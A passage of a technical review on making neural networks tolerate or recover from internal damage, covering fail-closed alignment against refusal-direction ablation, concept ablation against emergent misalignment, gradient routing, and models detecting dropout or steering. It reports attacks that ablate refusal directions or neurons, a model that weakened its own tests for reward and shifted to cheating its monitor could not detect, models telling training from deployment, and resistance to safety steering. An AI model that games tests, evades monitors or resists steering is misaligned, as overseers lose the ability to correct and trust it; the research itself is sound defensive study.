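A fire door that closes when its power fails is fail-closed. Coalson and Hong describe ordinary refusal as fail-open, because the model complies when one direction fails. Their method, fail-closed alignment, builds up new ways to refuse by repeating four steps ten times:

1. Find a direction whose ablation stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to the directions from all earlier rounds.
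3. Remove the span of these directions, which means every possible mixture of them, at all layers and tokens whenever the model processes a harmful request.
4. Train the model to refuse under this ablation, and to behave as before on harmless requests with nothing removed.

The finished model runs with all its directions in place.

Coalson and Hong find a direction by starting with the difference between average activations and adjusting it by gradient descent, so that adding it causes refusal and removing it prevents refusal. This method, called refusal direction optimization, comes from earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues. Using the difference alone gave Gemma2-2B similar protection but lowered its general accuracy by 5.1%, possibly because that direction overlaps with other features. A new direction cannot be a linear combination of the old ones, but this rule is weak because it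 rejects a direction of length 1 only if the part outside the old span is shorter than 0.00001.

Removing the span takes more care than removing the directions one after another. Let r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (1, 1, 1). Removing r₁ leaves (0, 1, 1). Removing r₂ from that leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 1), which has a component along r₁ again. The solution is to describe the same plane with perpendicular directions, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing both leaves (0, 0, 1), which has no component along r₁ or r₂. In general, if the columns of the matrix Qₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span r₁ to rₖ, then

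MFAₖ(h) = h − QₖQₖᵀh

MFA stands for multi-feature ablation. Coalson and Hong measured almost no additional delay from removing ten directions rather than one.

The training uses two losses. For a harmful request x and a refusal y, the safety loss is

L_safe = −Σₜ log f_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎; MFAₖ)

Here f_θ gives the model's probability for the next token yₜ, given the request and the earlier tokens y₍<t₎, with the span removed. A refusal token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.99 adds only 0.01. For harmless requests, the utility loss is

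L_util = Σₜ KL( f_θ₀(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ f_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

KL measures how far the current model's next-token probabilities are from those of the original model, f_θ₀, and is zero when they match. The total loss is L_safe + λL_util, with λ = 1. Adding the utility loss with λ = 2 raised Gemma2-2B's compliance with harmless requests from 40.8% to 94.5%, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

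The safety data contain 5,000 harmful requests. The utility data contain 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous, which discourage the model from refusing anything with a suspicious word. The original model writes the responses to both sets, and a keyword filter removes answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. Using the model's own responses keeps it from learning another model's style instead of a new way to refuse. On Gemma2-2B, this gave a 46.8% lower attack success rate than using responses prepared in advance. Llama2-7B already refused too many harmless requests, so Coalson and Hong instead used Llama3-8B's answers to the 200 dangerous-sounding requests, and trained on the answers directly rather than matching the original model's probabilities.

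The tests covered five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and six kinds of jailbreak prompt. These prompts do not damage the network directly, so the results show whether training under ablation also helps models resist attacks made through prompts. Compliance is the average of the rates on harmless requests that sound dangerous and on ordinary harmless requests.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Compliance | Forward passes per update |
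|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 95.4% | |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 11.1% | 77.8% | 1 |
| Embedding changes | 4.5% | 70.5% | 11 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 76.9% | 1 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 77.6% | 11 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 88.5% | about 2 |

Fail-closed alignment's 0.44-point advantage over latent adversarial training was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). On Gemma2-9B, latent adversarial training had a lower attack success rate (3.2% compared with 4.6%), mainly because one jailbreak succeeded against the fail-closed model 21.5% of the time. The larger and more consistent benefit of fail-closed alignment is that it causes less over-refusal. This was also true on a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, where it complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, compared with 64.9% for DeepRefusal, although DeepRefusal had a lower attack success rate (0.7%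 compared with 1.9%).

### How redundant the trained refusal is

The strongest evidence for redundancy comes from Llama3-8B. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten training directions from the finished model, its attack success rate rose from 0% to only 1%. They also trained a version with only the newest direction removed in each round, and removing all ten of that version's directions raised its attack success rate to 97%. With only the newest direction missing, the model can return to an older one, so it never has to learn to refuse with all of them removed.

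However, this contrast is partly a result of how the models were trained. The last round of fail-closed alignment removes all ten directions, so the 1% result shows that what the model learned in training carries over to new requests. The comparison model was never trained with all ten directions removed, and its failure shows why removing the whole span matters. These results don't show how the fail-closed model would perform under kinds of damage it wasn't trained on.

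There are also fewer working copies than directions. The first five directions have cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with the intact model's activations on harmful requests, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless ones. Directions six to ten have similarities close to zero on both. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have produced nonlinear ways to refuse, which a single direction cannot capture. If so, how the model stays safe after all ten directions are removed is still unknown.

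The first five directions seem to provide some redundancy against jailbreaks. Two of the attacks reduced the first two directions by 53% to 58% but the next three by only 25% to 45%, so the copies vary separately to some extent, which redundancy requires. In the finished Llama model, adding any one of five directions made it refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests, and three of them each made it refuse more than 90%.

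A better test of tolerance is to remove a direction that the training did not use. Coalson and Hong ablated two directions in each model, one from the simple difference in activations and one from the optimization method. Their description implies that they recomputed both for each trained model. The table shows the attack success rates for the optimized direction.

| Defence | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B |
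|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 44.0% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 6.5% | 16.0% | 4.5% | 22.5% |
| Embedding changes | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 3.0% | 23.5% | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 2.5% | 37.5% | 22.0% | 6.5% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

In the fail-closed Llama3-8B, one fresh direction therefore did far more harm than all ten training directions together (17% compared with 1%). Two defences that were simpler or needed less compute did slightly better on that model. Fail-closed alignment still had the lowest average across all four models and both directions, 2.5% compared with 5.5% for the next best. Its protection extends beyond the directions used in training, but the 1% figure overstates that protection.

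Coalson and Hong also tested removing individual units rather than directions. They ranked units by their contribution on harmful and on ordinary requests, then zeroed those that mattered only for the harmful ones, which earlier studies call safety neurons. In three of the four original models, this raised the attack success rate to at least 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. The fail-closed models typically lost about 19% of their accuracy before reaching that rate, so an attacker who breaks refusal this way is left with a less capable model. Llama3-8B was harder to break in both versions. The original reached 88% after a 13% loss of accuracy, and the fail-closed version reached 78% after a loss of nearly 25%.

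Models trained against ablation can still fail to refuse after other changes at run time. When Coalson and Hong started the model's answer with a few compliant words, fail-closed alignment lowered the average attack success rate across the five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama3-8B remained above 83%. Their training data, unlike DeepRefusal's, did not include harmful openings, and they acknowledge that some models may need them.

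Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude the separate threat of retraining the weights. Arditi and colleagues had already confirmed that fine-tuning on harmful examples can disable refusal in Llama-3-8B. *INSEP* (2026) compared several defences on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. After brief fine-tuning on harmful examples, every defended model's harm score was within 0.07 of the undefended model's.

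## Removing a feature during training so that the model does not depend on it

Deleting the refusal direction during training teaches a model to keep refusing without that feature. The same operation can also prevent a model from relying on an unwanted feature. If a developer deletes the feature while the model learns a new task, the model has to learn the task without it, and may still not rely on it once it is restored. Gradient routing, a related method, steers an unwanted ability into one part of the network, which the developer then deletes.

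### Why a missing feature stays unused

A spurious cue is a property that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a model computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the genuine cue and x₂ a spurious one. Each is +1 or −1, they always agree in training, and the target is x₁. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally and stops at 0.5 each. The table compares this with training in which x₂ is always set to zero. In the tests in the last two columns, x₂ is no longer set to zero.

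| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ ablated, w₂ starts at 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

When the input to w₂ is zero, w₂ gets no gradient and stays at its initial value. The spurious cue therefore has no effect on the output of the model in the second row, even when the cue returns. The third row shows that ablation prevents new dependence on a feature but does not remove existing dependence. A deep network may also learn to use another direction that carries the same cue.

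### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to address spurious cues and emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with the explanation that it was for a security course.

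The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and compare its activations with those of the original.
2. Extract directions from the difference, using principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into many separate features), and select those that represent the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing the span of these directions on every pass with the same projection as in fail-closed alignment.
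4. Run the finished model without the projection.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that the original experiments reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The method is expensive because the developer must first produce a misaligned model.

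Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted "persona" directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in their activations came only from the description. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, with the persona directions either left in place or removed.

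| Removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% |
| Persona directions | 0.0% |
| The same number of random directions | 27.5% |

The random control shows that removing a few arbitrary directions would not have worked. But the persona directions probably carry more of the model's activity than random ones, and Nadaf did not test a control matched for activity, so the difference may come from how much activity was removed. Timing also mattered, since removing the persona directions from a model that had already learned to misbehave eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

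As a side effect, the intervention lowered the fine-tuned model's score for giving the bad advice it had been trained on from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf derived both scores from the same alignment ratings, so anything that makes all answers safer lowers this score as well. But the result also fits the simpler explanation that the model could no longer represent a reckless adviser at all.

A penalty can be gentler than a projection. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected sparse-autoencoder features that could both cause misalignment in the original Llama-3.1-8B and repair it in a misaligned copy. For features that misalignment strengthens, they added this term to the training loss:

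L_block = average of Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ,₀)²

Here zₖ is the activation of feature k in the model being trained and zₖ,₀ is its activation in the original model. If the original value is 2, the penalty is 9 for a new value of 5 and zero for a new value of 1. The sign is reversed for features that misalignment weakens. On average across six kinds of bad advice or code, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by only 4.1% in relative terms, so preventing the spread of misalignment does not require losing the narrow task.

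With longer training, however, misalignment returned despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had started to use other features or layers for the same purpose. Nadaf reports no such return in a second pass through the training data under the full projection, though this is a short test.

Subtracting a feature's direction during training can be worse than doing nothing. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of a misalignment direction while training a model on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Subtracting random directions left it at or below the starting rate. Unlike projection, subtraction can reward the model for increasing its activation along the direction. Suppose that activation is 2. Projection sets any value to 0, so raising it during training does not help. Subtracting 5 gives −3, and if the task needs a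 value of 2, training can restore it by raising the original activation to 7. When the subtraction stops, the activation remains at 7.

The ablated directions also have to suit the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), ablating an Olmo model's own misalignment direction reduced the misalignment from training on bad medical advice, but ablating a direction taken from the same base model trained on insecure code increased it.

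### Routing an ability into a part that can be deleted

In ordinary training, chance determines whether an unwanted feature ends up in a part of the network that engineers can safely delete. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a simplified attention model in which three features each settle in a random head. With three heads, the probability that the unwanted feature has a head to itself is (2/3)², or 4/9.

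*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method in which the developer chooses in advance which region of the network will learn about an unwanted subject. Every example runs through the whole network, but the method blocks some gradients during the backward pass so that text about that subject updates only the chosen region. The developer deletes the region after training.

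In their largest language experiment, they trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed the updates for 20 words and word pieces about virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. The table shows the loss on new text, where a higher loss means worse predictions. Before the last measurement, they trained the damaged model for 32 steps on general text and then for 20 steps on two biology examples, and recorded the best result.

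| Text | Intact | Region deleted | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology relevant to weapons | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The second row shows that the deletion affected the subject beyond the 20 routed tokens. But deletion alone harmed general text more than biology, so the rest of the network had come to depend on the region. After a short repair, the loss on general text was only 0.032 above the intact model's, while the loss on biology was still 0.182 above. The removal was therefore selective only after repair, which also reversed much of the initial damage to biology.

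*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the method so that the network learns from the start to work without the region. This version, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently.

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Designated part only |
| Labelled as wanted | Designated part set to zero | All other weights |
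| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

In one experiment, researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each block, they designated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for deletion after training. During training, they set this part to zero for only a tenth of the non-biology articles. After the deletion, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, at equal performance on general topics. Its general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

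The team then retrained each model on biology and counted the steps it took to reach an ordinary model's biology loss.

| Removal method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology, so the last two models needed about 92 million tokens. This suggests that much of the biology knowledge was missing rather than suppressed. The model's slightly weaker general performance may explain part of the delay. Shilov and colleagues also retrained a filtered model that they had stopped early, at the same general performance, and its later recovery looked much the same.

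Filtering the data is simpler, but it fails when many unwanted examples have no label. Routing works better in that case because of an effect called absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful features in the designated part of the model, those features also help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. In a bilingual model trained so that its Spanish could be removed, the remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, or 0.7% of the total. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

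Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to several removable modules and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each MLP layer outputs

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is a permanent core, each other Eᵢ is a small module for one subject, and mᵢ is 1 or 0. One model can therefore serve a virologist with the virology module and everyone else without it. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

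Roland and colleagues score each loss by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach it. With half the training data unlabelled, an 800-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A score of 0.60 is far from total ignorance, because general language skill also helps a model predict specialist text. When all the data was labelled, the modular model resisted retraining about as well as filtered models, but the test used only around half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect more data to restore some of the ability even in filtered models.

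### Removing learned cheating

Routing can also remove behaviour that emerges during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles to solve in code. The model returned both its solution and the test for it, so it could earn the reward by weakening the test. An automatic monitor caught only one way of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes.

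Penalizing the detected cheating made the model switch to a form the monitor couldn't detect, which it used in about 26% of attempts. Ward and colleagues instead left the reward unchanged and added two sets of units to each MLP layer. Attempts flagged by the monitor updated only the "forget" set, while all others updated both. Before they deleted the forget set, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of every kind was close to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. A model with the same added units but without this restriction on updates still cheated in about 22% of attempts after they deleted its forget set.

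They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding tasks, half of which contained cheating. When instructed to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, compared with roughly 80% for the version without routing and 30% for a model trained only on honest records. Without such instructions, most methods led to low rates of cheating, and the advantage of routing was unclear. They ran each training method only once.

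### Tolerance can protect unwanted behaviour

Redundancy makes both wanted and unwanted behaviours harder to remove. Suppose an engineer has an 80% chance of finding each component that produces an unwanted ability. With one such component, removal succeeds 80% of the time. With three, each sufficient on its own and found independently, removal succeeds only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. The repeated ablation that made refusal redundant could in principle do the same for deception or knowledge of weapons. The BERT models trained with dropout were also slightly harder to edit, which may be a mild form of the same problem.

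Redundancy also makes ablation weaker evidence of what a part does. As with self-repair, a part can look unimportant because others make up for its loss, and training a network to tolerate missing parts is likely to make this mistake more common. One remedy is to test the part alone as well as ablating it. Ward and colleagues ran their model with only the forget set active and found that the cheating was concentrated there.

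A model can still use a part whose ablation has little effect, and can keep an ability that seems to have been removed. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to stop them from writing along the persona directions, then added those directions to the activations at increasing strength. If the edit had removed the disposition, restoring misalignment should have required adding the directions at a higher strength than in the unedited model, but the same strength was enough. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay in the space the edit had supposedly cleared.

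### Training tolerance selectively

The conflict is less severe if developers can choose what a network learns to tolerate. General dropout removes parts regardless of the input, so it encourages the network to build backups for everything. Selective gradient masking sets the designated part to zero only on wanted text. That part is always available on unwanted text, and training on labelled unwanted text cannot build a backup in the other weights. Training under refusal ablation is similarly selective because it removes the refusal directions only on harmful requests.

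The most direct evidence comes from Ward and colleagues, who tested their method without its usual "anchor" updates, which train the model in the form it will have after deletion. Across six small test environments, omitting these updates reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero in two and below the untrained model's level in a third. In the puzzle experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, omitting them made no significant difference. Such training is therefore sometimes essential, but a network may also learn enough tolerance without it.

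Selective training needs some labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour, so it gives little protection against behaviour nobody anticipated. It also can't cleanly separate abilities that rely on the same knowledge, such as making vaccines and making biological weapons. In the cheating experiments, attempts that the monitor did not flag updated both sets of units, so some useful skills could be stored in the forget set and lost when it was removed. Ward and colleagues think this may be one reason their method often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty.

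None of these experiments trained a single model so that one behaviour would survive damage and another could be removed. A direct test would route knowledge of a subject such as virology into a removable module while training refusal to survive ablation. Researchers would then delete the module and measure how quickly retraining restored the virology knowledge and how well refusal survived ablation of newly computed directions. Comparing this model with models given only one of the two treatments would show whether protecting refusal also made virology harder to remove.

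## Training a network to notice damage and recover

Dropout, noise training and repeated ablation train a network to keep working while damaged. A network can also be trained to remove the effects of damage by restoring its activations or correcting its output. Self-repair does a little of this within a single pass, but fuller recovery usually takes repeated processing, so that later steps can correct earlier errors.

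### Settling back into a stored pattern

The simplest network that restores its own activations is the Hopfield network, the early model of memory mentioned before. Each unit has the value +1 or −1 and connects to every other unit. To store a pattern ξ, the weight between units i and j is set by

wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ

or by the sum of these products if there are several patterns. The units then update one at a time:

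sᵢ ← sign( Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ ), summing over all j except i

A unit whose sum is zero keeps its value.

Suppose five units store the pattern (1, 1, 1, −1, −1) and a fault flips the second, giving (1, −1, 1, −1, −1). The second unit's weights from the other four are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so its sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and it returns to +1. Every other unit's sum has the same sign as the unit, so nothing else changes. The second unit would recover even after losing one of its connections, because the sum would still be 3.

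The network also recovers from any two flipped units. With three flipped, it settles into the stored pattern's mirror image, (−1, −1, −1, 1, 1), which is also stable. The stored pattern is an attractor, and the states that lead back to it form its basin of attraction. The network recovers perfectly if damage leaves it inside the basin and ends up with every unit wrong if it doesn't, so accuracy drops abruptly as damage increases, whereas a passive network's might decline gradually. Hinton and colleagues' word network made a similar kind of error when it produced the exact meaning of a different word.

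This kind of recovery works only if the fault is temporary. If broken hardware holds the second unit at −1, no update can fix it, although the other four units keep their correct values.

### Regrowing an erased region

Neural cellular automata do something similar with a learned update rule. *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* (Mordvintsev et al., 2020) trained a small network to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from one cell. Each cell in the grid holds 16 numbers: three for colour, one that marks living cells, and twelve with no fixed meaning. Every cell runs the same network of about 8,000 parameters, which computes a change from the cell's immediate surroundings and adds it to the cell's numbers. At each step, a random half of the cells skip the update, much as in dropout.

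At first, training only required the right picture after a limited number of steps. When the automata ran for longer, some pictures died out and others never stopped growing. To turn the finished picture into an attractor, the researchers kept a pool of 1,024 grids. Each training step drew a batch from the pool, ran it, and put the results back, so later steps often started from a finished or faulty picture. The researchers reset one grid in each batch to a single cell so that the rule would not lose its ability to grow the picture from scratch.

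They then erased half of the picture or cut a square from its centre. The lizard regrew well, although its training had never included erased regions. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Mordvintsev first saw regeneration in virtual butterflies and had not been aiming for it. But other automata trained with the same settings behaved quite differently after damage, and this training does not rule out uncontrolled growth or self-destruction.

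To make regrowth more consistent, the researchers erased a random circle from three grids in the batch before each training step. This widens the basin of attraction because the rule must also restore the picture from damaged states. The resulting automata were much more robust, even to rectangular cuts, which were not used in training. The researchers showed this in animations but reported no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

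Recovery is easier in this task than in most networks for two reasons. The damage erases only the cells' states, and every surviving cell still has the complete rule. The target is also one fixed picture, whereas a classifier or language model needs different activations for every input.

### Repair by retraining

If a fault permanently removes part of a network, further training can adjust the remaining weights. Meyes, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), using VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers. They zeroed a quarter of the filters in one of the two layers where ablation did the most harm. They then froze the layers before the damaged one and retrained the rest on the original images.

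After one pass through the 1.2 million training images, the network's top-five accuracy was within one percentage point of its original value. The initial drop in accuracy varied by up to 30 points between runs, but this made little difference to the recovery. In another experiment, the researchers alternated damage and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone. Accuracy still returned to within four points of the original.

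Such fast recovery suggests that the later layers only had to adapt to the remaining filters. But Meyes and colleagues did not train a network with equally few filters from scratch, so it is unclear how many of the lost filters the task needed. Retraining also requires the data and someone to notice the fault. Quick recovery is a drawback when the removal was deliberate, as with the biology knowledge that largely returned after retraining on two examples.

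### What counts as noticing damage

A deployed language model normally can't retrain itself, but it might detect damage as it runs and work around it. The kind of evidence needed to show this depends on how strong the claim is.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model's behaviour reflects the damage | Its output differs between damaged and intact runs |
| The model can report the damage | Its reports distinguish damaged from intact runs, and the damage does not shift its answers to unrelated questions in the same way |
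| The model can undo the damage | Its performance recovers while the damage continues, by more than in a comparison without the supposed correction |

If a model's performance falls as damage increases, its behaviour reflects the damage. Reporting the damage and undoing it are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the other.

### Recognizing dropout and noise

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to the attention and MLP outputs in every layer, but only at one sentence of the prompt. The model then answered a two-option question, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

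| Question | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two sentences was perturbed? | All models reached about 80% or more, and most reached 100% | Asked which sentence was about a certain topic, models still scored at least 95% at moderate strengths |
| Was this sentence perturbed? | Models said yes to at most 12.6% of intact sentences. At the top of the tested range, most said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise | When the right answer to an unrelated question was no, models said yes at most 17.1% of the time |
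| Was it dropout or noise? | Only two Qwen models improved steadily as both kinds of damage grew stronger | None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels gave the same pattern |

The controls matter because damage could bias a model toward picking the damaged sentence or answering yes, whatever the question. A model that always picked the damaged sentence would score only 50% on the topic questions. Fornasiere and colleagues also checked whether models assigned lower probability to damaged sentences. Most did not, and a damaged second sentence often received a higher probability than an intact one.

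Naming the type of damage was much harder. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards the word "dropout", and even at the highest noise level it identified noise correctly in only 14.5% of cases. With the labels "masking" and "jitter" instead, it did so in up to 86.7% of cases. Most models improved when the prompt included labelled examples. The two Qwen models learned more slowly or less well when the labels were swapped, which suggests that they already associated the words with the right kind of damage.

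A model's activations can contain information that its yes-or-no answers don't show. Olmo3.1-32B located damaged sentences well but rarely answered yes when asked whether a single sentence was damaged. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, had made it more likely to answer no in unclear cases. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a related effect for concept vectors, directions that represent a word such as "bread". When researchers added these vectors to the activations of Gemma3-27B, the model reported 10.8% of them. Ablating its refusal direction raised this to 63.8% and raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The ability to tell runs with added vectors from clean runs appeared only with preference training, whereas Olmo's ability to locate dropout and noise was already present after pretraining.

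The answers in Fornasiere and colleagues' experiments were single words, and the mechanism that produced them is unknown. The experiments also did not measure whether a model that recognizes damage tolerates it any better.

If developers apply dropout only in training, a model that recognizes it could tell training from deployment and behave differently in each. Dropout may be a weak cue at ordinary rates. By Fornasiere and colleagues' thresholds, six of the eight models could not locate it at 10%, the rate used for BERT and GPT-2. But according to their developers' reports, none of the eight had trained with either kind of damage, and a model that had might be more sensitive.

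### Reporting steering without resisting it

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the residual stream h at strength α, giving h + αv. A model needs only enough information to answer yes or no to report this, but its later layers would have to subtract an accurate estimate of αv to undo it. If α is 8 and they subtract 6v, a quarter of the added vector remains.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when they were being steered and to name the concept added. The best model detected 95.5% of additions of concepts it had not been trained on, up from 7.9% before training, and never reported steering in runs without it. The researchers then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions.

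| Model | Detection after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Every model became easier to steer, partly because of how the test counts failures. Under strong steering, the original models often wrote nonsense, which does not count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer. In that sense, the training made them more tolerant of the disturbance but no better at resisting its content. The training also weakened the models' safety training. Without any steering, Qwen2.5-32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%.

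The trained detector responds to particular directions rather than to damage in general. In Gemma-2-9B, it caught at least 89% of vectors whose cosine similarity to the kind used in training was about 0.8 or higher, and at most 9% of vectors whose similarity was below 0.3. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that later layers gradually rotate the added vector towards a shared direction that triggers the report. This process does not cancel the vector's effect on the answer.

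### Returning to the task under steering

A language model also reads each word it has written before choosing the next, so it can recover even if nothing inside a single pass repairs the damage. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied such recoveries by asking five models everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, counting a new attempt wherever the steered model explicitly began again.

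In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered the probability question with a description of body positions, said that it had made a mistake, and started again. Its score rose from 0 to 75, although the new answer still contained a stray reference to optics. Across 4,877 steered responses, the model restarted in 7.4%, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of responses. No model restarted in any of 7,892 responses without steering. McKenzie and colleagues chose the steering layer partly because recovery was clearer there, so the recovery rate may be lower at other layers.

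About half of the restarts led to a better score, but this is weak evidence that the model undid the steering. A restart usually follows a poor attempt, so a second try would often score higher by chance. The researchers therefore ran separate tests of what triggers a restart and what keeps the model on topic afterwards.

Off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, without any access to the disturbance in its activations. When the beginning of an off-topic response was copied into a fresh run with steering switched off, the model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In comparable runs with steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

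To test what happens afterwards, they compared scores for text written under steering, using a separate relevance scale.

| Text before the steered continuation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart, with its natural continuation | 54.5 |

On-topic context explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal process that opposes the steering. The comparison probably favours the natural continuations, because they come from 447 cases selected for successful recovery.

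An ablation gives some evidence that the network's internal features contribute to restarts. Zeroing 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while the rate was 7.9% when similar, randomly chosen features were zeroed. But on 20 new questions, zeroing all 26 features reduced successful recoveries from about 12 to 9, in roughly 240 responses each, and these counts are too small to confirm the effect.

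Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its restart rate to 31.7% and its recovery rate to 14.8%, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. Stronger resistance to steering would not always be desirable, because developers also use steering to make models safer, and the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering.

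Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial answers containing an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a fresh attempt, computing the loss only on the correction. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. The model was trained to write corrections without steering, whereas the cellular automata were trained to restore damaged states. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning under active steering might teach a model to resist it, but they have not tried this.

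## Testing whether trained tolerance holds against new damage

Llama-3.1-8B's training on artificial corrections would have looked successful if judged only by the number of restarts. Every method covered so far could be misjudged in the same way, because a network can learn to tolerate the damage used in training and still fail under slightly different damage.

### The order of the tests

A tester can start with the mildest test and work up to the hardest, using examples that played no part in training:

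1. Apply the same damage as in training.
2. Apply the same kind of damage at other strengths, such as stronger noise or more removed directions.
3. Apply other kinds of damage, such as zeroing units in a network that trained with directions removed.
4. Choose the damage afresh on the trained network. For refusal, this means computing new directions from the trained model's own activations, preferably by several methods.
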